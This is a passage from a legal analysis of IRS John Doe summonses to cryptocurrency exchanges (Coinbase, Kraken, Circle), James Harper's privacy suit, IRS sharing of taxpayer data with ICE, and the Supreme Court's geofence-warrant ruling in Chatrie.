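As evidence of the harm, the IRS pointed to customers it had never identified. Coinbase's records had no taxpayer number for over 1,300 people, and some accounts were under pseudonyms. After further help from the company, about 750 of some 13,000 customers remained unidentified. These customers had sold more than $100 million of cryptocurrency.

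The judge in the Kraken case was not persuaded. The IRS had identified all but 6 percent, and it could have asked for a second summons limited to the other 750. Its lawyers couldn't explain why it hadn't, and didn't claim that time had run out. He held that phases followed from the ordinary requirement that the IRS show why it needs each type of record, which is harder to do before it knows anything about the customer, and were not a separate rule that Corley had invented. He answers the objection about the 750 well, but the third objection less well, since an investigator who can't work out a customer's gain from one exchange's records may not know whom to name in the next summons.

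### What a year of resistance achieved

Coinbase failed to get the summons thrown out. Corley rejected all seven of its criticisms of the IRS's purpose and evidence, and denied its request for a hearing to test that evidence. But by refusing to comply, Coinbase made the IRS negotiate and then justify its demand for each type of record to Corley, who had approved all nine categories a year earlier.

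It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing was due to court pressure. Utzke swore that the IRS narrowed the summons only because of the negotiations, and would not have done so if customers had been as active as it expected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Court Orders Coinbase to Turn over Cryptocurrency User Data to IRS* that the agency had retreated once it saw that the court would not reward its original demand. The timing fits both accounts, since the IRS announced the change a week after a hearing and near the end of the negotiations.

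The think tank had wanted Corley to quash the summons. *Brief Of Amicus Curiae In Opposition IRS Summons in USA v. Coinbase* argued that merely narrowing an excessive demand rewards the agency for making it. This is a real problem, because an agency that risks only having its demand narrowed has little reason to start with a modest one. Coinbase made a related argument, that the narrowing itself was evidence of abuse, and Corley replied that no court had ever suggested such a rule. Such a rule could also discourage agencies from narrowing their demands, since they would expect a judge to hold the concession against them.

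According to Dechert's *U.S. v. Coinbase* (2017), even the think tank accepted that a well-tailored demand could identify people genuinely suspected of not paying tax. After the ruling, Coinbase said it would warn the affected customers before handing anything over. About 13,000 people received notices, and one affected customer, James Harper, later sued the IRS.

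## Kraken, 2021 to 2023: which records the court let the tax agency have

On March 30, 2021, government lawyers asked the court that had decided the Coinbase case to approve a John Doe summons to Kraken. It covered every US taxpayer whose Kraken accounts had at least $20,000 in cryptocurrency transactions in any one year from 2016 to 2020. The IRS again asked for records of identity checks and all correspondence, both of which Corley had refused in 2017, and for the money laundering alerts it had dropped from the Coinbase summons.

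Chief Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero could have approved the summons on the government's papers alone, but the next day he ordered the government to explain why he should not deny the petition. Tax Notes' *Government Must Show Cause for Service of IRS John Doe Summons* (2021) reproduces the order. Spero thought the government had probably met the three original requirements and could get "at least some form of summons", but he doubted that the request met the narrow tailoring requirement added in 2019. Karen Cincotta, the IRS agent on the case, had justified some requests only by asserting that the records "may be relevant" to identifying a user. Spero gave the government two weeks to defend each category of records separately and to say whether the more invasive requests could wait until the IRS had looked at basic account details and transactions.

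Government lawyers replied that the 2019 sentence had changed very little. Their brief, in Tax Notes' *Government Argues IRS John Doe Summons Is Narrowly Tailored* (2021), cites a House committee report on the law, according to which Congress wanted to ensure that the information was "at least potentially relevant" to the group's taxes and did not intend to change the *Powell* test. On this reading, almost anything in a customer's file would qualify.

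The lawyers narrowed the summons anyway. The IRS dropped its requests for correspondence, copies of identity documents, proof of residence and the list of devices each customer used. From the questionnaires Kraken used to check individual customers, it now sought only the answers about employment, net worth and source of wealth. The lawyers still objected to an investigation in phases, but they conceded that the IRS could ask for correspondence, identity documents and device records later, once it was looking into a particular customer.

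Spero approved the narrower summons on May 5. *IRS Can Serve John Doe Summons on Kraken Crypto Exchange* (Tax Notes, 2021) reproduces his short order, which said that further disputes about scope "would benefit from adversarial briefing" and left Kraken and its users free to raise any argument later. Kraken refused to comply, and in February 2023 the government petitioned the court to enforce the summons (Tax Notes, *DOJ Seeks Enforcement of John Doe Summons Against Crypto Exchange*, 2023).

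### What "no broader than necessary" means

The government argued that Spero had already decided in 2021 whether the summons was narrowly tailored, and that Kraken could not reopen the question. Spero disagreed in his June 30, 2023, enforcement order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Companies already can't challenge the factual findings behind the approval of a summons. He reasoned that if they couldn't challenge how much it asks for either, they would never get to argue that the IRS was asking for irrelevant records.

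The usual relevance test for a summons is generous. The IRS can have a record if it "might throw light" on whether a tax return is correct, although the federal appeals court for California requires a realistic expectation of this rather than "an idle hope". Spero also applied a standard from *Bisceglia*, the case about the worn $100 bills, that a summons should be "no broader than necessary to achieve its purpose".

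A record that could help the IRS is relevant, but it can still fail the necessity test if the IRS doesn't need it, given the other records it will receive and the question it is trying to answer at that point. Corley's refusal of passport copies in the Coinbase case is an example.

Spero connected the two tests by reasoning that the more speculative a record's relevance is, the more likely a demand for it is too broad. But he didn't always keep the tests separate. He accepted that a customer's employment and wealth "might shed light on a tax violation", which is nearly the definition of relevance, and then held that these records were "not relevant at this stage". The government has a reasonable complaint about this. It also argued that the IRS, not the company, should judge what an audit needs.

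The problem with the government's reading is that it gives the 2019 sentence almost no effect, since the IRS already had to show potential relevance. But it's hard to say how much the sentence changed in practice, because two years before Congress passed it, Corley had relied on the same phrase from *Bisceglia* and refused many of the same records.

### Which customers the summons covered

Kraken's data engineer counted 59,331 accounts that fit the IRS's description and estimated that the definition in the Coinbase summons would have covered 42,017. The Coinbase summons had counted each type of transaction separately, while the Kraken summons added all types together. A customer who bought $10,000 of bitcoin and sold it for the same amount that year would be in the Kraken group but not the Coinbase one. The Kraken summons also included people who only bought and held.

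Kraken asked for both of the earlier limits, and Spero refused. He noted that the IRS had accepted them voluntarily because of what it learned in negotiations with Coinbase. The tax code sets no minimum for taxable gains, and Cincotta had explained how someone could owe tax without selling. She also pointed out that the IRS often needs one year's purchase records to work out the gain on a sale in the next.

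The evidence that these customers were underreporting was in one way weaker than in the Coinbase case, where far fewer people had reported bitcoin transactions than held large accounts at that one exchange. The number of taxpayers reporting cryptocurrency had reached 88,040 by 2017 and 253,265 by 2020, which is more than the number of Kraken accounts above the threshold. Those taxpayers used many exchanges, so a large gap may still have existed, but this comparison no longer shows one. Spero instead compared the number of taxpayers reporting cryptocurrency with Kraken's total trading activity and its more than 4 million clients worldwide.

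A 2019 study of how people report income was better evidence. When nobody else reports a type of income to the IRS, about 55 percent of it goes unreported, compared with 5 percent when there is substantial outside reporting. Kraken did not report its customers' trades, which supports suspicion of them as a group, but the same reasoning would apply to customers of any exchange that didn't report.

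Kraken also warned that the group could include foreigners who had merely lived in the United States or used a computer there, and that European privacy law might forbid it to hand over their data. Spero rejected the first objection partly because Kraken apparently didn't ask its users whether they were US taxpayers, and so could not separate out the foreigners. He rejected the second because Kraken had offered no meaningful argument for it, so his order doesn't settle whether a properly argued objection under European law would succeed.

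### Which records the IRS got

Spero then went through the five remaining requests. He granted or refused the records in them as follows:

| Records the IRS wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name or user ID, birth date, taxpayer number, address, phone number, email address | Granted | Kraken did not object |
| Cryptocurrency purchases, sales, loans, transfers and new coins received | Granted, for 2016 to 2020 | Kraken did not dispute that the IRS needed its transaction ledgers |
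| Blockchain addresses and transaction identifiers | Granted, as Kraken adds them to its data | IRS tracing software works less well without them |
| Deposits and withdrawals of ordinary money | Cut to what the ledgers show | The government did not explain why it needed invoices and other documents |
| Internet (IP) addresses used to log in | Refused | Basic details would identify the vast majority of customers |
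| Past changes to a customer's details | Refused | Basic details would identify the vast majority of customers |
| Linked bank accounts and cards | Refused | Basic details would identify the vast majority of customers |
| Due-diligence questionnaires, including employment, net worth and source of wealth | Refused | Speculative until a customer's transactions give a reason to ask |
| Anti-money-laundering alerts and investigation files | Refused | Speculative until a customer's transactions give a reason to ask |

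The phone numbers and email addresses were a gain for the IRS because Corley had not included them in the Coinbase order. The government said it wanted them because the IRS tries to match three other details to its own files when a taxpayer number is missing. Coinbase also couldn't search its records by taxpayer number, and asked for phone numbers and email addresses when the IRS inquired about a particular person. If an agency is supposed to ask for basic records first and return for more on named people, the first set has to include whatever the company needs to find those people again.

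The IRS wanted past changes to customers' details because some people disguise their identities. Its lawyers gave the example of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market. An IRS agent found him through a personal email address in an old forum post, even though Ulbricht had tried to remove his details from the internet. Spero accepted that some customers might give false information, but found that this justified asking for more about only some of the 59,000. Kraken had also verified the identities of customers with its higher levels of account, and the IRS had identified most of Coinbase's customers from less complete records.

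The IRS also argued that linked bank accounts would help show where users' money came from. One Kraken user had been involved in more than $39 million of transactions since 2017, but his last tax return, for 2015, showed almost no income beyond small wages. Spero discussed linked accounts only as a way of identifying people, so he didn't really answer this argument. His approach can still handle the example, because with the user's name and ledger, the IRS could see the $39 million, check his returns and then ask for his linked bank accounts.

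The anti-money-laundering files are a harder case because they might show which customers had behaved suspiciously. The IRS argued that they could also spare people an audit, since a customer might already have given Kraken a good explanation for an odd transfer. Kraken's engineer answered that the logs also recorded routine events such as rejected deposits and changes in account level. A log entry would therefore have been poor evidence against anyone, though Spero denied the IRS the files without deciding how useful they were.

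He also refused the whole questionnaire request without separately discussing business customers. The IRS had argued that a company's answers were mostly basic identifying information, such as its legal name, tax number and contacts. His order still lets the IRS have a business's name and taxpayer number, but he didn't explain how much more information an agency may need to find out who is behind a company.

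The blockchain records may be the most revealing item Spero granted. Anyone can look up a transfer on a public blockchain if they have its identifier, called a transaction hash. With the hashes and wallet addresses, the IRS can follow coins after they leave Kraken and find a customer's accounts elsewhere. An IP address mostly shows roughly where somebody logged in. Corley had refused wallet addresses in 2017, but the government told Spero that the IRS had since become better at tracing transactions and now knew what its software required. The IRS also needed to trace transfers between exchanges to calculate gains. Spero judged necessity more by what the IRS had to work out than by how much a record would reveal.

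### The cost of complying

The government put the total at 59,351 accounts and about 160 million transaction records. That is roughly 2,700 records per account, and 18 times as many transactions as in the narrowed Coinbase summons. Kraken said full compliance could take "months or even years". Changes to customers' details, for example, were stored in encrypted logs that an employee would have to open one by one, which would take about 5,000 hours at five minutes each.

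The government answered that other John Doe summonses had produced similar amounts of data, that the IRS could reimburse some of the cost, and that anti-money-laundering rules already required Kraken to keep many of these records and be able to retrieve them. Spero didn't have to settle this dispute, because he had refused the records that were slowest to collect, since the IRS did not need them yet, and Kraken did not claim that the basic details were hard to produce. Kraken was already adding blockchain addresses to its transaction data, and the government was willing to wait for them. If the addresses had not arrived within six months, either side could return to court.

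The case gives little guidance on what a judge should do when an agency needs records that are very expensive to produce. *Rich crypto traders to face IRS scrutiny after judge rules against Kraken* (Weiss, 2023) quoted Spero as writing that courts won't refuse a summons just because it covers a great many records or costs a lot to obey, but that sentence does not appear in the order he signed.

To support its argument about cost, Kraken had to describe how its systems store and search customer data. It asked Spero to keep those details secret for security reasons, but he refused because Kraken had supported the request only with its lawyer's general statements.

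Kraken told affected users in October 2023 that it expected to hand over the records early the next month, according to The Block's *Kraken to share user data with IRS next month* (2023). Kraken also told them that it had persuaded the court to "substantially reduce" the number of clients affected, and The Block took the new number to be 42,017. But 42,017 was Kraken's estimate of how many clients the Coinbase definition would cover, and Spero had kept the broader definition. Kraken did win a large cut in the types of records it had to hand over.

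### The same demand in Massachusetts

On the day the government filed its Kraken petition, another IRS agent, John Mark Peil, signed a declaration supporting a summons to Circle, a Boston company that had owned the Poloniex exchange. The two summonses were almost the same. According to the government's brief, published in Tax Notes as *John Doe Summons Needed in Cryptocurrency Investigation, DOJ Says* (2021), the Circle summons applied the same $20,000 threshold to customers, covered the same five years, and sought the same six categories of records, including all correspondence and anti-money-laundering reports.

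Judge Richard Stearns approved the Circle summons on April 1, 2021 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Court Authorizes Service of John Doe Summons Seeking Identities of U.S. Taxpayers*), the day after Spero questioned the Kraken summons. The tax lawyer Townsend reported both rulings that day in *Actions by District Courts to (i) Approve a John Doe Summons* (2021). The law firm Faegre Drinker's note on the signed order, *IRS Is Cleared to Serve John Doe Summons on Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2021), lists account correspondence and due-diligence papers among the records the order covered.

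Peil justified the request for correspondence no better than Cincotta had. He wrote that it "may be relevant" to identifying an account's user and to finding other accounts the same person controlled. Spero had called almost identical phrases conclusory. The approval order the government drafted for Stearns, in Tax Notes' *DOJ Pushes for Summons in Cryptocurrency Tax Investigation* (2021), addresses narrow tailoring in only one clause, which repeats the statute.

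The government told Stearns in its brief that the court had enforced the Coinbase summons only in part, but not that Corley had refused to give the IRS customers' correspondence and identity checks. An opposing lawyer would probably have raised this first, but Stearns heard only from the government. Spero already knew about the refusal because Corley was a judge on his court.

The government had better evidence of underreporting than in 2016. In 2019 the IRS had sent cryptocurrency owners more than 10,000 letters, which led to more than 1,000 amended returns and $13.1 million in tax assessments. It had also found unreported trades by individual Circle customers. When it summoned Circle's records on some of them by name, it received login histories, messages and, for some, passport images. This evidence is strong grounds for suspecting the group, but the Circle summonses also suggest that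 the IRS could have gotten the more intrusive records later, one customer at a time.

Circle could still have refused to comply and made the government defend each request in court, as Kraken did. Without such a challenge, the IRS was entitled to ask Circle for six categories of records on every customer in the group, while it got basic identifying details and transaction data from Kraken.

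## James Harper's lawsuit: what customers can do after their records are handed over

In August 2019 the IRS wrote to James Harper that it had information about one or more cryptocurrency accounts he had held, and that he "may not have properly reported" his transactions. Harper had opened a Coinbase account in 2013, deposited bitcoin he had mostly earned as a consultant, and emptied the account by early 2016. He says he paid all the tax he owed, and the judges who dismissed his case assumed this was true.

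Harper knew about the Coinbase summons and had joined the Competitive Enterprise Institute's brief against it, but he didn't realize that it covered his own account. This was partly because Coinbase had said it would notify affected customers and he never got a notice. His lawyers say this in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. He learned that his account was covered roughly 21 months after Judge Corley ordered Coinbase to hand over the records. Most customers follow this kind of litigation much less closely, so they are even less likely to find out in time to object.

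In 2020 Harper asked a federal court in New Hampshire to make the IRS destroy or return his records, to bar it from taking such records from exchanges in the future, and to declare the summons law unconstitutional as applied to him. He also asked for damages, but lost that claim early and did not appeal it.

The first judge dismissed the case because the Anti-Injunction Act forbids lawsuits that try to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax. Harper's only victory came in 2022, when the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Hampshire, reversed that decision because he was contesting how the IRS got information, not what he owed. A second trial judge dismissed the case on its merits in 2023, and the First Circuit upheld that dismissal in *James Harper v. Daniel I. Werfel* (2024).

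### Why the First Circuit ruled against him

Judge Kermit Lipez, writing for the three-judge panel, held that the third-party doctrine defeated Harper's privacy claim. He considered the names, transaction logs and account statements directly comparable to the checks and deposit slips in *Miller*. Coinbase had also warned its customers that it might disclose their information to law enforcement.

Harper relied mainly on *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision that protected phone location records. Lipez answered that years of financial records give a much less detailed picture of someone's daily life, and that a phone reports its location without its owner doing anything, while a Coinbase customer chooses to trade. Harper also cited an appeals court decision that protects the contents of emails. Lipez considered that case different because an email provider only carries messages between other people,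 while an exchange creates and uses its own records of the trades it handles.

The most important part of the opinion for class demands is a footnote. Harper pointed out that *Miller* concerned one suspect, while the Coinbase summons concerned thousands of people. Lipez replied that the number of other customers doesn't change what any one customer can reasonably expect to keep private. He wrote that the rule against fishing expeditions helps decide whether a search is reasonable, a question a court reaches only if there has been a search. On this reasoning, customers have no more Fourth Amendment protection against a demand for everyone's records than against a demand for one person's.

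Harper also argued that the Coinbase records were his own papers, which the company held for him. Lipez asked what law made them his, and Harper's opening brief didn't identify one. At the hearing, his lawyer pointed to phrases such as "your account information" in Coinbase's terms, but that was too late. Lipez added that information about Harper is different from the records Coinbase made from it.

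The Fifth Amendment requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes someone's liberty or property. Harper argued that this entitled him to notice and a chance to object. The court held that he had lost no protected interest. It also relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision, which held that an agency can use subpoenas to collect evidence about a person without telling him.

That left Harper's claim that the summons had never met the statutory requirements for a John Doe summons. The trial judge had rejected it, refusing to reopen another court's decision to enforce the summons. The First Circuit rejected it because people can generally sue over an agency's conduct only after the agency has taken a final action. Lipez thought a summons was an early step in an investigation, "far upstream" of any decision about a particular taxpayer.

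This reasoning is least satisfying for customers who have done nothing wrong. Customers can contest a later IRS decision that they owe tax, but if the agency finds nothing in their records, it may never make a decision they can contest, and it can keep the records anyway.

### The strongest replies

Harper's petition to the Supreme Court made a better property argument than his earlier briefs had. Coinbase had promised in its contract to keep his information private, and his lawyers argued that this gave him the right to exclude others from it. But the same contract let Coinbase disclose records in response to a valid subpoena or court order, and Coinbase had disclosed Harper's under a court order. Harper could still say that the order's validity is in dispute.

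His second argument was that the doctrine grew out of targeted investigations and should not extend to a "dragnet" like the Coinbase summons. The Supreme Court had said in 1983 that it might treat dragnet surveillance differently. Lipez was right that the Court had never done so, but it had not ruled that out.

The third argument, probably the best of the three, concerned the blockchain. With a customer's wallet address, the IRS can trace past transactions, as it wanted to do in the Kraken case, and watch new ones as they happen. Corley had denied the IRS wallet addresses, but Harper's lawyers said evidence in his case showed that Harper's had been revealed. The IRS disputed this. Lipez thought the exposure was reasonably likely, either directly or through analysis of the transaction data, but he ruled against Harper because the information was still financial. He added that Harper could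 have traded without an exchange.

Harper also feared that hackers would get the records from the IRS and that criminals would use them to find and rob cryptocurrency owners. The First Circuit didn't consider whether the Constitution protects people from such a leak, because he had barely raised the point. His fear is reasonable, since a contractor's employee, Charles Littlejohn, leaked confidential IRS data to news organizations between 2018 and 2020, according to ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout*.

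The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, as InvestmentNews reported in *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data*. CryptoSlate's headline, *Supreme Court confirms IRS right to access customer data from crypto exchanges*, overstates what happened, because declining to hear a case leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

### Would *Chatrie* change the result?

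A year later, in *Chatrie*, the Court protected phone location records, as it had in *Carpenter*. Solove (2026) writes in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that the ruling sharply limits the third-party doctrine. If so, Harper's case might come out differently today.

The ruling weakens both distinctions Lipez drew. He had stressed that the records in *Carpenter* covered a very long period, but WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion as protecting location records "even though for only a limited time". He had also stressed that Harper chose to use an exchange, but the *Chatrie* majority refused to treat people as sharing private information just because they use their phones in ordinary ways, and many people now trade and pay through phone apps.

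Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, asked whether the police now need a warrant for records of payments on the app Venmo. Mondaq's *Cell-phone Location And The Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the majority didn't answer. It reads the holding as formally covering only location data but giving defendants a strong basis for challenging demands for financial records from apps. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately and took an approach closer to Harper's property claim. He looked at whether statutes and company contracts make the data the customer's own, according to National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026).

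The best argument that Harper would still lose comes from the majority's reasoning. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read that reasoning as depending on two questions: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the customer shared them so that the company could use them. Harper might win on the first question but would have trouble with the second. An exchange can't carry out a trade without knowing who is trading what, so its customers want it to see and use that information.

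Names and transaction logs would probably remain unprotected. The status of wallet addresses is less clear because they can reveal transactions that Coinbase had no part in and that Harper never told it about. The government could answer that those transactions are on a public ledger. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to bank or exchange records.

Even if a court decided that the summons was a search, the IRS could argue that the search was reasonable. The trial judge in Harper's case had accepted that argument because the summons met the *Powell* conditions. Harper objected that *Powell* interpreted a tax statute, not the Fourth Amendment, and the First Circuit left the question open.

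### What the IRS can do with records it already has

Section 6103 of the tax code limits what happens to the records once the IRS has them. Congress adopted these limits in 1976, the same year as the John Doe procedure, after Watergate exposed officials who had used tax information to harass the administration's enemies. The IRS can't share "return information" with another agency unless an exception applies. Return information includes data the IRS collects to work out whether someone owes tax, so it should cover records from a John Doe summons.

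One exception lets the IRS share taxpayer information with another agency for criminal investigations that don't concern tax. The agency must request it in writing and include the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS can then give the information only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and only for that purpose.

The Trump administration tested this exception in February 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for information on about 700,000 people under final deportation orders. ICE later expanded the request to about 1.28 million people. The IRS answers about 30,000 requests in a typical year, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows*.

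ICE sent the IRS a data file, and the IRS released a person's last known address if the name and Social Security number matched its own records. For the address, the IRS checked only that ICE's field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code, and didn't compare it with the address on file. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, 42,695 of them found by matching numbers in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

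The nonprofit Center for Taxpayer Rights sued, along with a small-business group and two unions. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked further sharing unless the IRS strictly followed the statute. Her opinion, *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), noted that ICE had listed one employee, or a few, as personally engaged in each of tens of thousands of investigations. The government argued that an official could be directly engaged in an investigation that starts with a high-level view of the data. Kollar-Kotelly held that passing information to colleagues was not enough.

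In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had lacked a proper address. Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported that Kollar-Kotelly then found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". That number counts each time the IRS released an address without confirming that ICE had supplied one, not each time it sent information about the wrong person. An IRS official estimated that the address ICE supplied was incomplete for less than 5 percent of the people whose addresses the IRS disclosed. In some of those cases the address field contained phrases such as "Unknown Address".

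The government had won a related case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), two days earlier. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses alone in response to a valid request, even on a large scale. It also held that the groups suing couldn't challenge the written agreement between the agencies, because the agreement only restated duties the law already imposed.

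On September 8, 2026, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the IRS in the Center for Taxpayer Rights case. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that any random five or nine digits could trigger a disclosure, according to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026). The judges found that the procedure probably broke the law both by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not restricting the information to officials working directly on each case. The government complained that the order would hinder criminal investigations, and the panel answered that the government's disagreement was with Congress.

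The panel also held that the data-sharing procedure was a final action, which people can challenge in court. Harper had lost his statutory claim because a summons is not a final action. So customers may have a better chance of stopping an agency from sharing their records than of contesting how it got them, at least when the sharing follows a fixed procedure.

But a court may struggle to undo the sharing. The D.C. Circuit said that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). ICE was not a defendant in that case. A Massachusetts judge barred ICE and its parent department from using the data they had received, and the government appealed to the First Circuit. Manganis's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the judges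 suggested at an October hearing that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's private returns. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

People whose information the IRS discloses unlawfully can also claim $1,000 for each disclosure, or more if they can prove greater losses. But they would first have to find out about the disclosure. In the ICE case, the number of violations became public only because organizations sued and the IRS had to explain its procedure to the courts.

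### Passing customer data to another regulator

Suppose the IRS had used a John Doe summons to get a cloud company's customer list, and the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, wanted a copy. Under the criminal investigation exception, the department would have to supply each customer's name and address, so it could not ask for everyone who had spent more than a certain amount, the kind of request that makes a class demand useful. It would also need a criminal investigation, and wanting to know who the largest customers are, or to check whether they need a license, would not be enough.

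The protection is weaker than it looks, though, for customers the Commerce Department could already name. The law gives the most protection to information that taxpayers themselves supply, such as their returns, and prosecutors generally need a judge's order to get it for a nontax case. Records that a company handed over about its customers are outside that category. The IRS might therefore need a judge's approval to collect the records but not to pass some of them to criminal investigators.

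Section 6103 protects only tax information. If the Commerce Department got the same customer list directly from the cloud company, the limits on sharing it would have to come from the department's own statutes.

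## Chatrie v. United States: warrants that search a provider's data for unknown suspects

Police looking for an unknown criminal can do what the IRS did with Coinbase: describe a group and have a company find the people who fit. If the records are sensitive, police usually get a warrant first. A reverse warrant orders a company to search its users' data for unknown people who match a description, such as everyone whose phone was near a bank during a robbery. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a reverse warrant.

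On May 20, 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. When she said she couldn't get at that much money, he pulled out a gun, made the manager open a safe and left with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned little else. In June they asked a magistrate for a warrant addressed to Google, which recorded the movements of many phones through a service called Location History. The Supreme Court described how officers then carried out the warrant in three steps:

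1. Google gave them location data, without names, for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. The data covered 19 users.
2. The officers chose nine of the 19, and Google showed where those phones had gone over two hours, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

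One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it.

Investigators call the circle a geofence. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Uber and others received them too, but only Google is known to have responded. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The legal questions remain because police can search other companies' data in the same way.

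### Why getting the data was a search

Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude Google's data. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* quotes an opinion by the chief judge of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, which pointed out that no court had ruled on such warrants when Detective Joshua Hylton applied for this one. The Fourth Circuit also ruled against Chatrie, but its judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that they had.

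Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion built on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police already suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores when they got, without a warrant, his phone carriers' records of which cell towers his phone had used. The Court held that taking seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements at almost no cost.

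Kagan found Location History even more revealing than the tower records, which had placed Carpenter in an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles about 101 times a day. Google could place a phone within about 20 meters, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on.

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person. Kagan answered that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and that police can pick the hours that interest them. She also denied that the Fourth Amendment applies only above some minimum amount of information. In the Court's best-known wiretap case, from 1967, agents had recorded 18 minutes of calls. A government lawyer conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan thought this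 concession defeated the argument, because officers can't know what the data will show before they get it.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. The Court had refused to apply it in *Carpenter* because location records reveal far more than the bank slips in *Miller* or the dialed numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, and because phone owners don't really choose to share them, since simply using a phone creates them. The government said Location History was different because users had to turn it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so.

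Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt didn't tell them how often Google would record their location or that the police might get the data. She also thought a rule that depended on a feature's popularity would be unworkable, because users could lose their protection when other people stopped using it.

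The test was the same for Chatrie, one of 19 strangers, as for Carpenter, a suspect. This fits Lipez's view in Harper's case that the size of a group doesn't affect one member's privacy. A class demand probably isn't exempt either just because it takes little from each person.

### Emails, bank records and the separate opinions

Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when a company stores them. The case wasn't about emails, so this comparison is not a ruling on them, but it strongly suggests that police need a warrant for private files in the cloud. Repeating *Carpenter*, she called location data "qualitatively different" from bank records and dialed numbers, and she did not question the decisions that left those records unprotected.

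Gorsuch reached the same result through his property approach. He concluded that the data were Chatrie's because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorized disclosure. The data remained Chatrie's even though Google held them and could use them for some purposes, just as a driver who gives his keys to a valet still owns the car.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the majority had drawn no workable line between location data and bank records. Card payments can show which clinics a person visits and which religious groups he gives money to, and paying by card is about as hard to avoid as carrying a phone. Alito took this as a reason to leave all such records unprotected, though someone who accepted the comparison could also conclude that bank records deserve protection. He also complained that the Court had decided a question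 about an obsolete procedure in a case where the good-faith exception would almost certainly defeat Chatrie anyway.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined only that last complaint. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented on narrower grounds. She accepted *Carpenter*, which Alito had opposed, but thought Chatrie had voluntarily given Google information about his movements in public.

### Whether a warrant can cover a crowd

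The Supreme Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant was supported by probable cause and described precisely enough. Chatrie compared the initial sweep to a general warrant. He also objected that officers, not the magistrate, had decided whose movements and names to get. The government answered that it needed only probable cause to believe that Google's database held information that would help solve the robbery.

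*Gates* left open whether there must be probable cause for the database as a whole or for each person in it. The robber seemed to be on his phone, so Google's records probably included him. But if exactly one of the 19 users was the robber, the chance for any one of them was about 5 percent. It rose to 11 percent when the group was narrowed to nine and 33 percent when it was narrowed to three. The police also hoped to find accomplices and witnesses, which somewhat strengthens the case for the wider group.

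Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were unconstitutional. The officers had promised only to "attempt" to narrow the list and had given no criteria for narrowing it. They first asked for additional movement data and account information for all 19 users, and they cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users they settled on had traveled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

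The most far-reaching objection is that no geofence warrant can be valid. The Fifth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted it in *United States v. Smith*, a case about the robbery of a postal driver. To find the few phones inside the circle, Google had to search the location records of hundreds of millions of users, with no suspect in mind. The judges considered this a general search, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. On their reasoning, police can't fix the problem by drawing a smaller circle or asking about a shorter time, because Google still has to search everyone's records.

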